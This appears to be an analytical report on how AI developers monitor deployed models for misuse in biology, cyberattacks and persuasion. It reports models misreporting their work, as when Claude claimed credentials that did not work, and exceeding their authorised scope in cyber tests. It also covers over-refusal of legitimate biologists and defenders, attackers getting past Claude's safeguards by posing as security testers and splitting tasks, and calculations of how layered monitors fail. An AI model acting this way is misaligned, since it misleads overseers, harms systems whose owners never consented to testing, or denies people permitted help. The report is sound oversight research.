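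How far this applies to later models depends on why people failed. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that some skills are easier to learn by watching. A more knowledgeable model would probably help little with those skills. But the models also recommended wrong DNA sequences and reagents. A later analysis of the transcripts by SecureBio and RAND found frequent incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Better models can avoid such errors, so the benefit may well have grown since 2025. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

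Hong and colleagues caution against using their estimate as a worst case. A real attacker might work for longer than eight weeks and become better at questioning a model. However, the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and, unlike a real attacker, did not have to find their own materials.

### The monitors and their error rates

OpenAI's threat model for ChatGPT agent assumes that an attacker would have to keep questioning the model for weeks or months. The company therefore has several chances to intervene: the model can refuse, a monitor can block the answer, and staff can ban the account.

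OpenAI's rules sort biological content into three classes. "Weaponization" covers help with no likely legitimate use. "High risk dual use" covers detailed help with designing, changing or growing an organism, which vaccine researchers also need. "Low risk dual use" covers general explanations. OpenAI trained the model to refuse weaponization requests and to give no detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics.

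Two automated monitors check all of ChatGPT agent's traffic, including its use of tools. A fast topic filter picks out anything related to biology and passes it to a reasoning model, which assigns it to a class and decides whether the user may see the answer. OpenAI published these results in July 2025:

| Monitor | What it separates | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic filter | Biology from everything else | 96.0% | 73.7% |
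| Reasoning monitor | Weaponization and high-risk help from other biology | 83.8% | 64.7% |

The reasoning monitor can still let an answer through after a false alarm from the topic filter, so that error only uses some extra computing power. A false alarm from the reasoning monitor blocks a legitimate answer, and about 35% of its flags in the test were false. OpenAI made that test deliberately hard, with borderline questions and attacks that an earlier version had missed, so results in ordinary use could differ considerably. OpenAI did not report what share of harmless requests the monitor flags, so outsiders can't tell how many biology students are wrongly denied answers.

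A rough calculation shows why OpenAI also needs to review accounts. When red-teamers with relevant PhDs tried to extract dangerous help, the model alone gave a safe response 87.9% of the time. If the monitors caught unsafe responses in the other 12.1% at their published rates, and each layer failed independently, about 2.4% of attempts would succeed, or 1 in 42. An attacker with several weeks could easily make 42 attempts. The layers probably don't fail independently, since a prompt that hides its purpose well enough to get past the model may also get past the monitors. The UK AI Security Institute found seven "universal" attacks, which each work across many harmful requests, in early versions of the product. OpenAI fixed all seven before launch.

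These figures are more than a year old, and OpenAI described its GPT-5.6 safeguards as its most robust yet. Outside tests still show large differences between models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

One layer of safeguards can also hide a fault in another. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of the model that rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening when its classifiers were off. The versions with full safeguards refused all such requests, so ordinary users' conversations would not have revealed the problem. OpenAI corrected it before release.

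All the published error rates are for biology. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent system card describes no equivalent topic filter for chemistry, although the rating covers both biology and chemistry.

### Bans and police referrals

OpenAI combines automated scans with review by biological-threat experts to find accounts to ban. It tries to recognise banned people who return under another account and may report extreme cases to the police. Before launching ChatGPT agent, it sent two days of red-team traffic through this process. The process put every tester active on those days in the queue for high-risk cases, and staff banned them all. This was an easy test, because the testers sent harmful requests one after another, while a careful attacker would spread them out.

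OpenAI's card gives no count of real bans, and no developer seems to publish one regularly for this category. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) also reports the disclosure. The case shows that monitoring can find worrying use by trained people as well as novices. It can't show what share of such use Anthropic finds, and the phrase "could support" leaves open whether anyone meant to build a weapon.

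### The cost to biologists

SecureBio's BioTIER test measures the trade-off between answering safe questions and refusing dangerous ones. Its 542 prompts range from harmless biology to subjects that SecureBio thinks nobody should get help with. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99% of the safe prompts but refused only 66% of the dangerous ones. One Anthropic model answered only about 37% of the safe prompts in October 2026 and about 57% by early November, according to SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026). A biologist could have had a question refused one month and answered the next, and a refusal rate in a system card may be out of date within weeks.

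Developers' main answer is to give vetted researchers more freedom. When it launched ChatGPT agent, OpenAI was building a trusted access programme for work such as biodefence. Members would get detailed answers to dual-use questions, but weaponization requests would stay blocked. OpenAI said it would consider an applicant's security and biosafety controls as well as the intended use. Anthropic offers the same underlying model as Fable 5.1 for everyone and as Mythos 5.1, with looser biology safeguards, for researchers who pass its Life Sciences Verification Program. Google DeepMind plans to look at giving the UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab trusted access to its Gemini models, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

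Under these schemes, safety depends on the vetting and on each member's own security, as OpenAI acknowledges. Anthropic's September case raises doubts about the vetting, because a scientist with a plausible project is the kind of person these schemes are meant to admit. Members are also harder to monitor, since their legitimate work would trigger many of the usual alerts.

### Whether use can confirm a rating

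Conversations can provide good evidence of intent. A request for help evading the checks on DNA orders has few innocent explanations, and a series of such requests over several weeks has even fewer. A developer can also learn from conversations which steps people want help with, and whether its threat model left any out.

The text of a conversation rarely shows whether the model's help worked. An attacker has no reason to report back, and a user who stops asking may have succeeded, given up or switched to another model. Even complete logs may not show this. Hong and colleagues had records of every participant's AI use and tested the cells to determine who had succeeded at cell culture. Neither the amount of use nor the number of images uploaded predicted success.

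The absence of known attacks is also weak evidence that a model gives attackers no help. Suppose, for illustration, that ten groups a year make a serious attempt, and each has a 1% chance of success without AI and a 2% chance with it. The chance of a year with no successful attack would be about 90% if the model gave no help and 82% if it doubled each group's chance of success, so one such year would barely favour "no help". Ten such years would favour it by less than three to one, and the model would have been obsolete for most of that time. Safeguards make the record even less informative, because a High rating applies to the model without them.

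The same limit applies to agents that act alone. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has ever started a biological weapons project, but argues that inquiry should continue anyway.

Evidence from use could still help correct a rating that is too low. If novices began describing experimental results that only trained people normally achieve, a developer would have reason to raise the rating. Vetted laboratories could also report which of the model's suggestions worked, but their reports would mostly show what the model does for experts, which is more relevant to Critical and CB-2 than to High and CB-1.

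For novices, the most direct check is another laboratory trial. For an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Their trial ended in August 2025, and they published the results in February 2026. At the 2026 rate of releases, developers would put out several new flagship models in that time.

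## Monitoring for cyberattacks

Developers can learn far more about cyberattacks than about biological weapons from real use. Attackers break into computer systems every day, most break-ins do limited damage, and victims often have some record of what happened. OpenAI has also given its highest ratings in this category, so there are now both test results and real attacks to compare.

### The High and Critical thresholds

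A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do things its makers did not intend, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of one. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the makers do not yet know about and so have not fixed.

OpenAI rates a model High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit how many attacks people can carry out, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. A model reaches Critical if, with tools but no human help, it can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical systems and write working exploits for them. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

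OpenAI's High rating is mostly about the volume of cyberattacks a model could enable, while its Critical rating is mostly about their novelty. A model rated High might let a criminal group carry out fifty break-ins instead of five, all by familiar methods. OpenAI considers novel operations the more serious threat because defenders can't predict them. It does not define "hardened" or "many" in the thresholds, which makes the Critical rating harder to check.

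### How the ratings rose in 2026

| Date | Model | OpenAI's cyber rating |
|---|---|---|
| February | GPT-5.3-Codex | High (the first model OpenAI treated as High) |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | High |
| 7 August | Astra, before release | Critical not ruled out |
| August | GPT-5.6-Cyber | High |
| 1 September | Astra | Critical |
| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber | Critical |

The first High rating followed a rapid rise in scores on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a test system and retrieve a hidden "flag". GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. OpenAI warned in December that its next models might reach High, and it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February 2026 as a precaution. By September it had retired its capture-the-flag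 test because the test was saturated.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, in which a model has to turn 41 known flaws in V8, a JavaScript engine, into working exploits. OpenAI suspects that the score is inflated. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, recalled a different published one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version too, and used two zero-days during the test.

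The strongest evidence came from attacks on real software in a laboratory. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard research tools, but no hints. After 29 hours, Astra had a working exploit for a widely used browser, but the experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra adapted the exploit to the public version in another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra started from an ordinary user's account and gained full control of a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours.

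In a test by Irregular, an outside security company, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This is hard to reconcile with the Critical threshold, which requires exploits in "many hardened" systems. Irregular may use a stricter definition of "hardened", and OpenAI may have evidence it has not published. Critical still seems the sensible rating, since rating the model too low would be worse than rating it too high. However, outsiders can't confirm the rating from OpenAI's tests on one unnamed browser and one unnamed operating system.

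The evidence for GPT-6 Cyber is easier to check, because Mozilla and the Linux maintainers can test the flaws that OpenAI reports to them. According to CNA, OpenAI used the model to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, including 588 that were previously unknown (zero-days). GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 166 with the same testing system, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). A working exploit for a confirmed zero-day directly demonstrates part of what the Critical threshold describes, whereas a biology quiz only approximates what a novice could do in a laboratory.

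The Linux work cost $1.2 million, according to a TechCrunch report cited in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). That is about $1,270 for each of the 948 exploits, so a well-funded attacker with a similar model could probably afford the same search.

### A simulated attack on a company network

To carry out an attack, an intruder has to find a flaw and also move through a network, often for days, without losing track of the plan. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes "The Last Ones", a test of this longer task. It simulates a corporate network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance. The Institute estimates that the whole attack would take people 20 hours.

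In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that point, so the Institute expects better results with a higher limit.

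Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts a month later. With only ten attempts for each version, chance could explain the difference between them. But the newer version also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder describes Cooling Tower as an industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten.

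Neither simulation included active defenders or the security software that companies commonly run, and the model was not penalized for setting off alerts. The Institute therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has gained access to them. It plans to build simulations with active monitoring and real-time responses.

Even a modest defence could make a large difference over 32 steps. Suppose defenders have a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each step. Only 0.95³², or about 19%, of otherwise successful attacks would get through, and a success rate of 60% would fall to about 12%. Each of the ten attempts also started afresh, while a real company that notices one failed attack may be ready for the next. But a real attacker can adapt to the defences or choose an easier target.

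### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-documented case of real misuse predates all of these ratings. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

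Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work.

The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also divided the work into tasks that looked acceptable on their own. According to Anthropic, the sustained activity revealed the attack. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, several per second, which no person could match. A classifier that judged each request separately would have had much less evidence of an attack.

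Anthropic did not say when the campaign started, so the delay before detection is unknown. After detecting it, Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations. Ten days is quick for a human investigation but slow compared with the attack. In another of Anthropic's examples, Claude took two to six hours to extract and sort the contents of a database. Anthropic said afterwards that it was developing ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

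Outsiders could check very little of this when Anthropic published its account in November. Anthropic named no victims and gave no technical indicators, such as network addresses, that other companies could search for in their own records. Victims and authorities that Anthropic contacted may be able to confirm parts of the account. Everyone else has to rely on Anthropic for the attribution to China and the 80–90% estimate.

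The case is closer to OpenAI's High threshold than to Critical. The attackers mostly used existing open-source tools, and their own software mainly connected these tools to Claude. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have credentials that didn't work, so people had to check its results. Even so, the group automated much of a campaign about five months before OpenAI first treated a model as High. A developer that waited for a High rating before monitoring cyber misuse could have missed a similar campaign. The case doesn't mean OpenAI rated its own models too late, because the attackers used another company's model.

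### Threat reports in 2026

Later reports cover more cases in less detail. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks and influence operations. The main cyber cases, according to CyberScoop, include a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, Chinese undergraduates who ran an "exploit foundry", and break-ins linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters. The public may have learned of some of these operations as much as nine months after Anthropic stopped them.

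These cases do not show how common such attacks are. According to WDBO, Anthropic said that they "aren't typical misuse" and that it had chosen the most notable and novel ones.

A broader dataset covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found them through automated safeguards and investigations. About 67% had used AI to develop offensive tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Anthropic concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out for how they coordinate AI systems rather than for their technical skill. It then updated its classifiers to detect this behaviour.

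That is a good use of monitoring data, but the dataset includes only accounts that Anthropic caught. Suppose 1,000 careless attackers and 100 careful ones use a model, and the developer catches 80% of the careless group and 20% of the careful one. The careful attackers would make up 9% of all attackers but only 2% of the bans. If the developer retrained its classifiers on those bans alone, it might improve mainly at catching careless attackers, most of whom it already catches.

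OpenAI has said less about how often people misuse its models for attacks. CNA reports that in November the company was seeing more attempts, both by malicious cyber actors and by groups trying to distil its models. The rise could reflect more attackers, more users or better detection. Google could test its own figures more directly than most developers because it owns Mandiant, a company that investigates break-ins. In principle, it could compare suspicious use of its models with what Mandiant finds on victims' networks.

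### Why monitoring works better here than in biology

When an attacker uses an AI agent, much of the attack passes through the developer's systems. The records can include the agent's commands and the target's replies, so investigators can often see whether the model's help worked. Anthropic used such records to find that Claude had claimed to have credentials that didn't work. By contrast, a biology experiment takes place in a laboratory that the developer can't observe.

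Victims and security firms also have their own evidence of attacks, which could help developers measure recall. Suppose security firms find that attackers used a certain model in 50 break-ins. If the developer had already flagged the attackers in 30 of them, its recall would be about 60%. Developers can't make this comparison in biology because far fewer attacks are known.

In practice, the estimate would probably be too high, because security firms tend to notice noisy attacks, which the developer is also more likely to catch. Records on a victim's network may show what an intruder did without showing which AI model, if any, the intruder used. To make the comparison, developers and security firms would have to share times, network addresses and other details. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with industry partners, but outsiders can't tell how well the two sets of records match.

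Developers can also often act on what they find. Anthropic warned organisations targeted by the espionage group, and software makers can fix a flaw once someone reports it. Most attacks fall far short of a catastrophe, so a developer can use early cases to improve its detectors before a worse attack occurs.

This advantage is smaller for the attacks that OpenAI worries about most. Its threat model for Astra includes an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars. Hundreds of cases of ordinary fraud would provide little evidence of how well the monitoring would stop any of these attacks, and the first such attack could do too much damage to be an acceptable way to find out.

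### When attackers and defenders ask the same questions

A security tester who finds a possible flaw often has to show that someone could exploit it, so that the software's makers know how urgently to fix it. An attacker needs the same demonstration. The difference is whether the system's owner has given permission, and an AI developer usually can't establish that from the conversation. The espionage group took advantage of this uncertainty by claiming to be testing defences.

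OpenAI makes Astra refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk, and gives its monitors more of those users' history. It also assesses cyber risk across whole operations rather than single requests.

Ordinary users still get very little help with offensive work. In OpenAI's test, Astra with its standard safeguards completed 2.4% of requests to create proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a flaw is real. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have run into high refusal rates across the leading models.

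### Trusted access for security work

OpenAI's main response is to relax the limits for vetted users through a programme called Daybreak. The Daybreak Blue tier gives defenders a general model without the system-level cyber safeguards. OpenAI recommends this tier for most defensive work, such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red offers specialised models for developing exploits and for authorised penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its own systems.

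With Daybreak Blue, Astra's completion rate rose from 2.4% to 92% for proof-of-concept exploits and from 7.4% to 76.9% for simulated attacks on a client's systems. Astra still fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a test of more advanced cyber work, and it refused every task in a test of remote exploits. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI offers only through Daybreak Red, completed 95% of the same remote-exploit tasks.

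Most defenders may not need the more permissive tier. The Next Web reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber, an earlier Daybreak Red model, was worse than ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol at finding vulnerabilities and writing reports, but better at narrower offensive tasks.

According to The Vanguard USA, OpenAI says that "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber first to selected Daybreak Red customers and planned to extend access to all approved ones within weeks. Security teams at Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco were among the early users.

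Monitoring is still necessary after vetting, because an attacker can steal a member's account and a member can work outside the agreed scope. If 5,000 members each had a 0.1% chance of losing control of their account in a year, attackers would take over about five accounts a year. OpenAI added stricter identity and account-security requirements when it released GPT-6 Cyber, and the model now checks in with OpenAI more often during high-risk work.

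OpenAI also monitors for rule-breaking by the model, which became a more pressing concern after the Hugging Face breach in July. In tests without special instructions, GPT-6 Cyber avoided exploiting services outside the authorised scope 99.93% of the time, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. This is a large improvement, from roughly one violation in 18 tests to one in 1,400. However, a tester may run an agent for thousands of tasks, and a single violation could damage a system whose owner never agreed to the test.

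Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, tested permissive Daybreak Red models in a mock power plant. GPT-6 Cyber found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in engineering software that manages data from protective relays. The testing led OpenAI to refine its safeguards.

Some security researchers complain that Daybreak Blue is too restrictive and leaves them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA. The complaint has some merit, since those attackers need nobody's approval and no developer can monitor them. How much the attackers gain depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best restricted ones. If the gap is large, OpenAI's limits deny attackers an important advantage, but if it is small, the limits mainly slow down defenders and the case for wider access is much stronger.

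## Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is difficult to test and monitor because people who change their minds after talking to an AI model rarely have a reason to complain, and they leave no record like the traces of a break-in on a victim's network. OpenAI has changed its approach to persuasion twice since 2023.

### How the category came and went

In the 2023 beta of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rated a model's persuasiveness by the kind of human effort it could match. Strong persuasion is normally rare because it takes people a lot of work, but a model can produce persuasive content up to its own level at almost no cost.

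| Level | What the model's content can match or do |
|---|---|
| Low | Persuade as well as a low-quality article |
| Medium | Persuade as well as typical human writing, such as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper, or a conversation with a random person |
| High | Persuade as well as a "country-wide change agent" |
| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest |

OpenAI compared a model rated Medium for persuasion to a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce, which could help scammers as well as political campaigns. It thought a model rated High could dramatically affect elections. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored Medium or lower with safeguards in place.

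The scale had a wide gap in the middle. OpenAI did not say where a professional campaigner belonged, who is much more persuasive than a random stranger but much less persuasive than someone who changes a whole country. OpenAI also had no direct way to test for the High level, since nobody can run an experiment on a national election.

When OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025, it argued that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It said it would rely on rules against using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, on investigations of misuse, and on work with lawmakers and other companies on labelling AI-generated media. It did not say which of the five criteria persuasion did not meet.

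Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected outside reactions in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Courtney Radsch of Brookings objected that the decision ignored context, because persuasion can be especially dangerous to children, people who know little about AI and people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that detects manipulated media, thought the decision was a mistake, given that models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might drop risks from their policies just as their models came close to posing them.

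The most detailed criticism came from Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He noted that OpenAI had not kept persuasion even as a Research Category, and guessed that persuasion had failed the requirement for harm to be instantaneous or irremediable. He thought it could be irremediable in practice, because persuaded people don't want it undone. He accepted that society could deal with Medium models, but not with one that could convince almost anyone of almost anything, including that it was harmless.

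An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously, defended the change. He said persuasion was hard to evaluate before release and much vaguer than a chemical attack or a cyberattack, so handling it through the terms of service was reasonable.

Goldman and Kahn also reported that some members of the European Parliament had a similar complaint about the EU's draft code of practice, which had made testing for such risks voluntary. The finished code requires signatories to assess "harmful manipulation" as a systemic risk, so OpenAI has to consider the category again. In its 2026 document on how it follows the code, OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for its other three categories, but says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation.

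### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a manipulation threshold in September 2025. It told a reporter that its new tests for manipulation included human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

The threshold is still in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026). A model reaches the threshold if, over the course of its interactions with people, it can "systematically and substantially" change their beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, and severe harm could reasonably follow. Google DeepMind labels the threshold exploratory. Version 3.1 introduced lower "tracked" levels for earlier warning, but only for weapons and for risks from AI research and misalignment.

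Google DeepMind recommends the same protection against theft for a model that reaches this threshold as for one that reaches its cyber threshold. It decided against stronger protection because it expects manipulation to cause harm more slowly and thinks society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. OpenAI gave a similar argument for removing persuasion from its framework.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also define "harmful manipulation" somewhat differently. OpenAI's definition emphasises influence operations and other coordinated campaigns, while Google DeepMind's covers effects on people who talk to the model. A model that writes a million posts for other people to read could be a serious problem under OpenAI's definition without meeting Google DeepMind's threshold. Neither company gives a number for how much opinion has to change. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety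 Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability. An undefined word like "substantially" leaves a lot to that judgement.

### Can monitoring replace testing?

OpenAI's argument for monitoring manipulation instead of testing for it rests mainly on influence operations, which are coordinated attempts to sway public opinion, usually by people who hide who they are. An operation's effect depends on how many accounts these people control, who follows those accounts and whether journalists repeat the story, none of which can be measured by testing the model.

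Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report supports the argument. Only one of its cases, which concerned distillation, involved the company's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Almost any recent model can write a believable political comment, so a threshold that stops only the most persuasive new model would leave propagandists with many others to use.

Campaigns are also relatively easy to recognise. For example, one account might ask a model for 200 comments on the same trade dispute, each in the voice of a different citizen, and the comments might then appear under 200 social media profiles. An investigator could identify this as a campaign without a theory of persuasion.

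Suppose a man asks a chatbot about immigration policy and gets a fluent, one-sided answer that changes his mind. The conversation looks like millions of others because it involves one account, a sincere question, no coordination and no wrongdoing by the user. If another company runs the chatbot, the developer might find an instruction to persuade people, but a charity or a stop-smoking service could use the same instruction. If the one-sidedness comes from the model itself, there is no such instruction to find.

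Monitoring also can't show how much the man's opinion changed, or whether it would have changed anyway. That requires an experiment with a comparison group. OpenAI's argument is therefore convincing for influence operations but weak for manipulation in conversation, although OpenAI's category includes any "strategic distortion of human behavior".

### Debaters and canvassers against AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest direct comparison so far, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three of its four experiments, each participant rated one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Participants were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI model. A control group chatted with a model about a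 non-political topic.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI persuaders were six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, instructed to persuade by providing information.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion they caused | AI's lead over them |
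|---|---|---|
| 132 random crowd workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The last row compares the coached debaters with AI in the same later experiment. Measured that way, the gap before coaching was 6.0 points, so coaching may have helped, but the debaters' own improvement was too small to rule out chance. No individual human persuader had a higher estimated effect than the AI average.

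The AI models' main advantage seems to have been volume. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under these limits, the models made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all conditions, the total number of claims, true or false, predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

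That is worrying, because participants were bad at spotting falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. A developer that waits for users to report manipulation will therefore miss much of it. The result supports Mowshowitz's argument that persuaded people won't raise the alarm.

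In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence. The experiment measured actual donations, but giving away part of an unexpected pound is a much smaller decision than deciding how to vote.

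Most of the effect had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026. From the first three experiments, 2,782 people answered, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation. The decay is evidence for OpenAI's view that the harm is often reversible, at least after one conversation. Nobody has tested whether a daily conversation would sustain the effect.

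On OpenAI's 2023 scale, these models would clearly have passed Medium, since they beat both random people and experts. They are nowhere near Critical. Of the participants who began by opposing a position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the groups of human persuaders. That is a large effect, but far from the "almost anyone" in the definition of Critical, and the positions did not obviously go against people's interests. It is impossible to say whether the models reached High, because its definition mixes the skill of an argument with the influence of the person making it.

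The experiments also weaken the claim that persuasion can't be measured, but they were slow. They ran from October 2025 to May 2026, and developers released several generations of models in that time. A developer could run a smaller experiment before a major launch and use a cheaper proxy, such as the number of claims per conversation, for routine updates. The proxy would need regular checks against new human data, because a future model might persuade in some other way.

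### Google DeepMind's tests on its own model

Hackenburg and colleagues mostly measured persuasion, which differs from manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines rational persuasion as giving people facts and reasons that they can examine. Manipulation bypasses or weakens their ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information.

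They therefore measured both efficacy, which is how often people change their beliefs or behaviour after talking to the model, and propensity, which is how often the model uses any of eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. Another language model counted the tactics, after the researchers had checked its judgements against human ones. The distinction matters for EU law because the AI Act bans manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, so a model could use them constantly without breaking that rule if they never worked.

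Google DeepMind published the first results with Gemini 3 Pro in 2025, and the full paper covers nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. The researchers assigned them at random to one of three groups:

- one talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics;
- one talked to a model with the same goal but no such instructions, and with orders not to deceive;
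- one read cards with one-sided information and did not talk to a model.

On public policy, both versions of the model were better than the cards at changing beliefs and getting people to agree to sign a petition. The instruction to manipulate made no significant difference. In the investment study, both versions made people more willing to stake their own bonus, and the manipulative version was better at strengthening their existing beliefs. On supplements, the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs, and only the manipulative version was better than the cards at reversing them.

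Results also differed between countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a model that looks harmless in a British test may be harmful in India. The number of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict success.

A common monitoring idea is to have a classifier look for guilt, fear and false urgency in a model's answers. This is worth doing because those tactics are objectionable even when they fail, but counting them would be a poor measure of how many people changed their minds. In the policy study, a model told not to deceive was about as effective as one told to manipulate. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that this is because a long list of claims can persuade without obviously manipulative language.

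These effect sizes can't be compared directly with those from the debating experiments, because the control group here read one-sided arguments instead of chatting about something neutral. The studies also used invented funds and supplements, because harming participants would be unethical. King (2026) adds in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that behaviour in these controlled settings does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world.

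### How investigators find operations and grade their reach

An investigation often starts outside the AI developer, when a social media platform finds a network of fake profiles or a researcher notices the same phrases on several websites. The developer can then search for the accounts that generated the text. It can also start with an account on its own service that keeps asking for comments in different voices, and look for those comments online.

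When an influence operation uses a model hosted by its developer, the developer can see the instructions, which may reveal the operation's purpose and sometimes the client, while the social media platform can see the profiles, followers and replies. If the operation uses downloaded weights instead, the developer cannot see the instructions.

To grade how far an operation has spread, investigators often use the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, a specialist in influence operations, published in 2020. It has six categories:

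1. The operation stays within one community on one platform.
2. It appears on several platforms without spreading beyond its first community on any of them, or reaches several communities on one platform.
3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media report its claims.
5. Celebrities or other prominent people repeat them.
6. It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence.

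Investigators can apply the scale while an operation is still running because it depends on visible spread, not on people's beliefs. A high category therefore does not prove that an operation changed people's minds.

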